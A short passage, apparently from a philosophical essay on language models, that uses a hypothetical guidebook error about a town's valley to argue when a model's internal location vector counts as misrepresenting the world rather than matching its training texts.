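A defender of the text-only view could still say that the vector was wrong about the texts' content, because most texts put Warsaw in the right place. To answer this, researchers need a place that most texts get wrong. Suppose that a popular guidebook put a small town in the wrong valley and other writers copied it, but the judges who trained the model checked answers about the region against a map. If the model's vector puts the town in the guidebook's valley, and its answers about distances and routes fit that location, the vector matches the texts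 but not the town's real location. That would be a success for a model trained only to predict text, but it is a misrepresentation in this model, because its training included checks against the map.
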